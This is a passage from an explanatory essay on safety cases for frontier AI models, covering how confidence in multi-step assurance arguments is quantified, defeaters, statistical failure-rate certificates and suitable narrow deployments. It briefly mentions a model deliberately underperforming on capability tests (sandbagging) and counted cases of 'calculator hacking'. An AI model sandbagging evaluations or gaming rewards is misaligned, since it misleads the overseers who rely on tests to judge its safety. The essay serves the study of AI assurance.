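OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. The pass rate of leading models on its public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI has since audited that benchmark too.

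### Confidence in safety cases for frontier models

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Barrett and colleagues' cyber-misuse example starts from the claim that deploying a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. One part of the argument is that the model would not help with conventional attacks, even without safeguards. Another part covers new types of attack, which can't be tested for before anyone has imagined them, so it relies on the developer noticing one within a day, revising the safety case within five days and taking the model offline within one more day.

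Barrett and colleagues give these three steps illustrative confidences of 60%, 90% and 80%. All three must hold, so under independence they multiply to 43%. Four further claims, which link the steps to the evidence and to the conclusion, bring the total down to 20%. A more cautious method adds up all the doubts instead. The total doubt then exceeds 100%, so the guaranteed confidence is zero. (The paper says that this sum is exact when the doubts are independent, but it is exact only when no two of them can come true together.)

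Each extra step in a chain like this adds doubt, whereas an extra leg in a multi-legged argument can remove some. Adding a second, independent leg of equal strength to the weakest step would raise confidence in that step from 60% to 84%, but confidence in the whole argument would rise only from 20% to 28%, because the other steps would remain as doubtful as before.

Barrett and colleagues follow Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method, which tests the logic of an argument before attaching any probabilities. Reviewers look for defeaters, specific reasons why a claim may be false. For an inability claim, one defeater might be that the model deliberately did badly in the tests. If reviewers sustain a defeater, the developer has to change the argument or the system. Every claim that depends on the affected step counts as unsupported, however high its probability, until somebody refutes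 the defeater or accepts it as a remaining doubt.

They recommend that the team that wrote the argument search for defeaters first, followed by others in the company and then outsiders. They cite an external review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. Reviewers with no stake in the conclusion may also help with the shared mistakes discussed in the previous section, though they will usually depend on the developer's evidence.

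Someone must still supply the probabilities. Barrett and colleagues suggest using a panel of language models as the experts, which would make the estimates easier to reproduce. But a panel can make the same error every time, and the correlations measured between models suggest that a large panel may give only as much information as two or three independent judges.

### Statistical certificates and calculated confidence

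Levy and Perl propose that a public authority set the acceptable failure probability, which keeps that political decision separate from the measurement. A regulator could also repeat the test without access to the model's internals. The resulting certificate does not cover deliberate attacks or inputs outside the stated domain, so it could support a claim about ordinary use but not about misuse.

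After each random change to an input, their method records the highest confidence that the network gives to any wrong answer. It then fits a bell curve to these values and calculates how often they would cross a threshold. With language models and random typing errors, the values often don't follow a bell curve, so the formal guarantee no longer holds. In one check, the estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the true figures of about 94%. But an error of that size is larger than the total failure probability allowed by a claim of 10⁻³, which is 0.1%.

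They illustrate the proposal with an emergency braking system and a limit of 10⁻⁹ per operating hour, borrowed from aviation. They bound the error with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average can lie from the true average. They mention that the inequality gives the required sample size but do not calculate it. If one image counts as one demand, 99% confidence requires ln(100)/(2 × 10⁻¹⁸), or about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, which would take 73 years at a billion images per second.

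*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) extends the belief, disbelief and uncertainty of CUBICS from test results to whole arguments. The assessor has to choose a rule for combining two lines of evidence. Suppose each line gives a belief of 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.2. The rule for independent lines raises the belief to 0.89, while the rule for dependent lines averages the two and leaves it at 0.8.

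Even when the two lines of evidence are treated as independent, the result is cautious by Bloomfield and Littlewood's standards. With half of the uncertainty counted in the claim's favour, each line alone leaves a doubt of 0.1 and the two together leave about 0.056, whereas multiplying the doubts would give 0.01. The combined doubt is higher because Herd and colleagues' rule pools the evidence as if it were one longer series of observations, rather than treating one line as a safeguard against the failure of the other.

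Their definition of independence also requires only that the two bodies of evidence do not overlap, so two teams could meet it while relying on the same mistaken assumption. The method can deal with this if the assessor attaches the shared assumption to the conclusion as an explicit condition, but someone has to notice the assumption first.

### Should a safety case contain numbers?

Supporters of quantification argue that a decision-maker needs to know how much doubt remains and which part of an argument causes most of it. A stated threshold also gives outsiders something to check. Levy and Perl complain that current laws require developers to document their procedures but don't specify what failure rate the documents should establish.

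Critics can point to Barrett and colleagues' own result that both of their methods tend to give a more thorough argument a lower score, because it usually has more steps. Assurance 2.0 lets assessors adjust the figures to compensate, but the adjustments are subjective. Barrett and colleagues report that Bloomfield and Rushby advise using such probabilities mainly for less critical systems and treating absolute values with caution. Barrett and colleagues found credible figures hard to obtain, but thought that trying to obtain them improved the safety case.

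Numerical estimates are much easier to justify when later events can show them to be wrong. OpenAI counted cases of calculator hacking and found that its forecast was wrong by a factor of 21. Nobody can check in the same way whether 60% was the right confidence in a developer's ability to notice a new type of cyberattack. Such figures can still help identify which doubts matter most, but a regulator would have little reason to approve a model because the overall confidence was 95% instead of 90%.

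### Which uses come closest?

A developer has a better chance of meeting the assumptions if the model does one narrow job, because a narrow job can avoid many of the obstacles to using traditional safety cases for AI. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists several of these obstacles: developers discover what a model can do only after training it, there is often no settled right answer to compare its output with, and an outside supplier may update the model in ways the operator doesn't control.

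The case study is a system that helps a government evaluate tenders. Its task is limited, but it is otherwise a poor candidate for a statistical claim, because experts may disagree about which bid is best and bidders have a strong incentive to learn what wording the model favours.

Sorting a company's internal emails by department would be a better candidate. The company has logs of real messages, its staff know where each one should go, and employees have little reason to mislead the sorter. The company can draw emails at random from last month's traffic, so the test results are independent if the model handles each email separately. At most ten errors in about 2,000 emails would support the claim, with 99% confidence, that the error rate is below 1%. The company would have to either keep the same version of the model or repeat the test after each update. In both cases, it would have to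 take new samples as the traffic changed.

Outside evaluators usually have no such logs. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, consider whether published conversations could replace them. Williams and colleagues found that WildChat, a collection of such conversations, gave weaker but still informative forecasts for ChatGPT. An evaluator who uses WildChat to bound a failure rate still needs evidence of how much its conversations differ from the traffic the model will receive.
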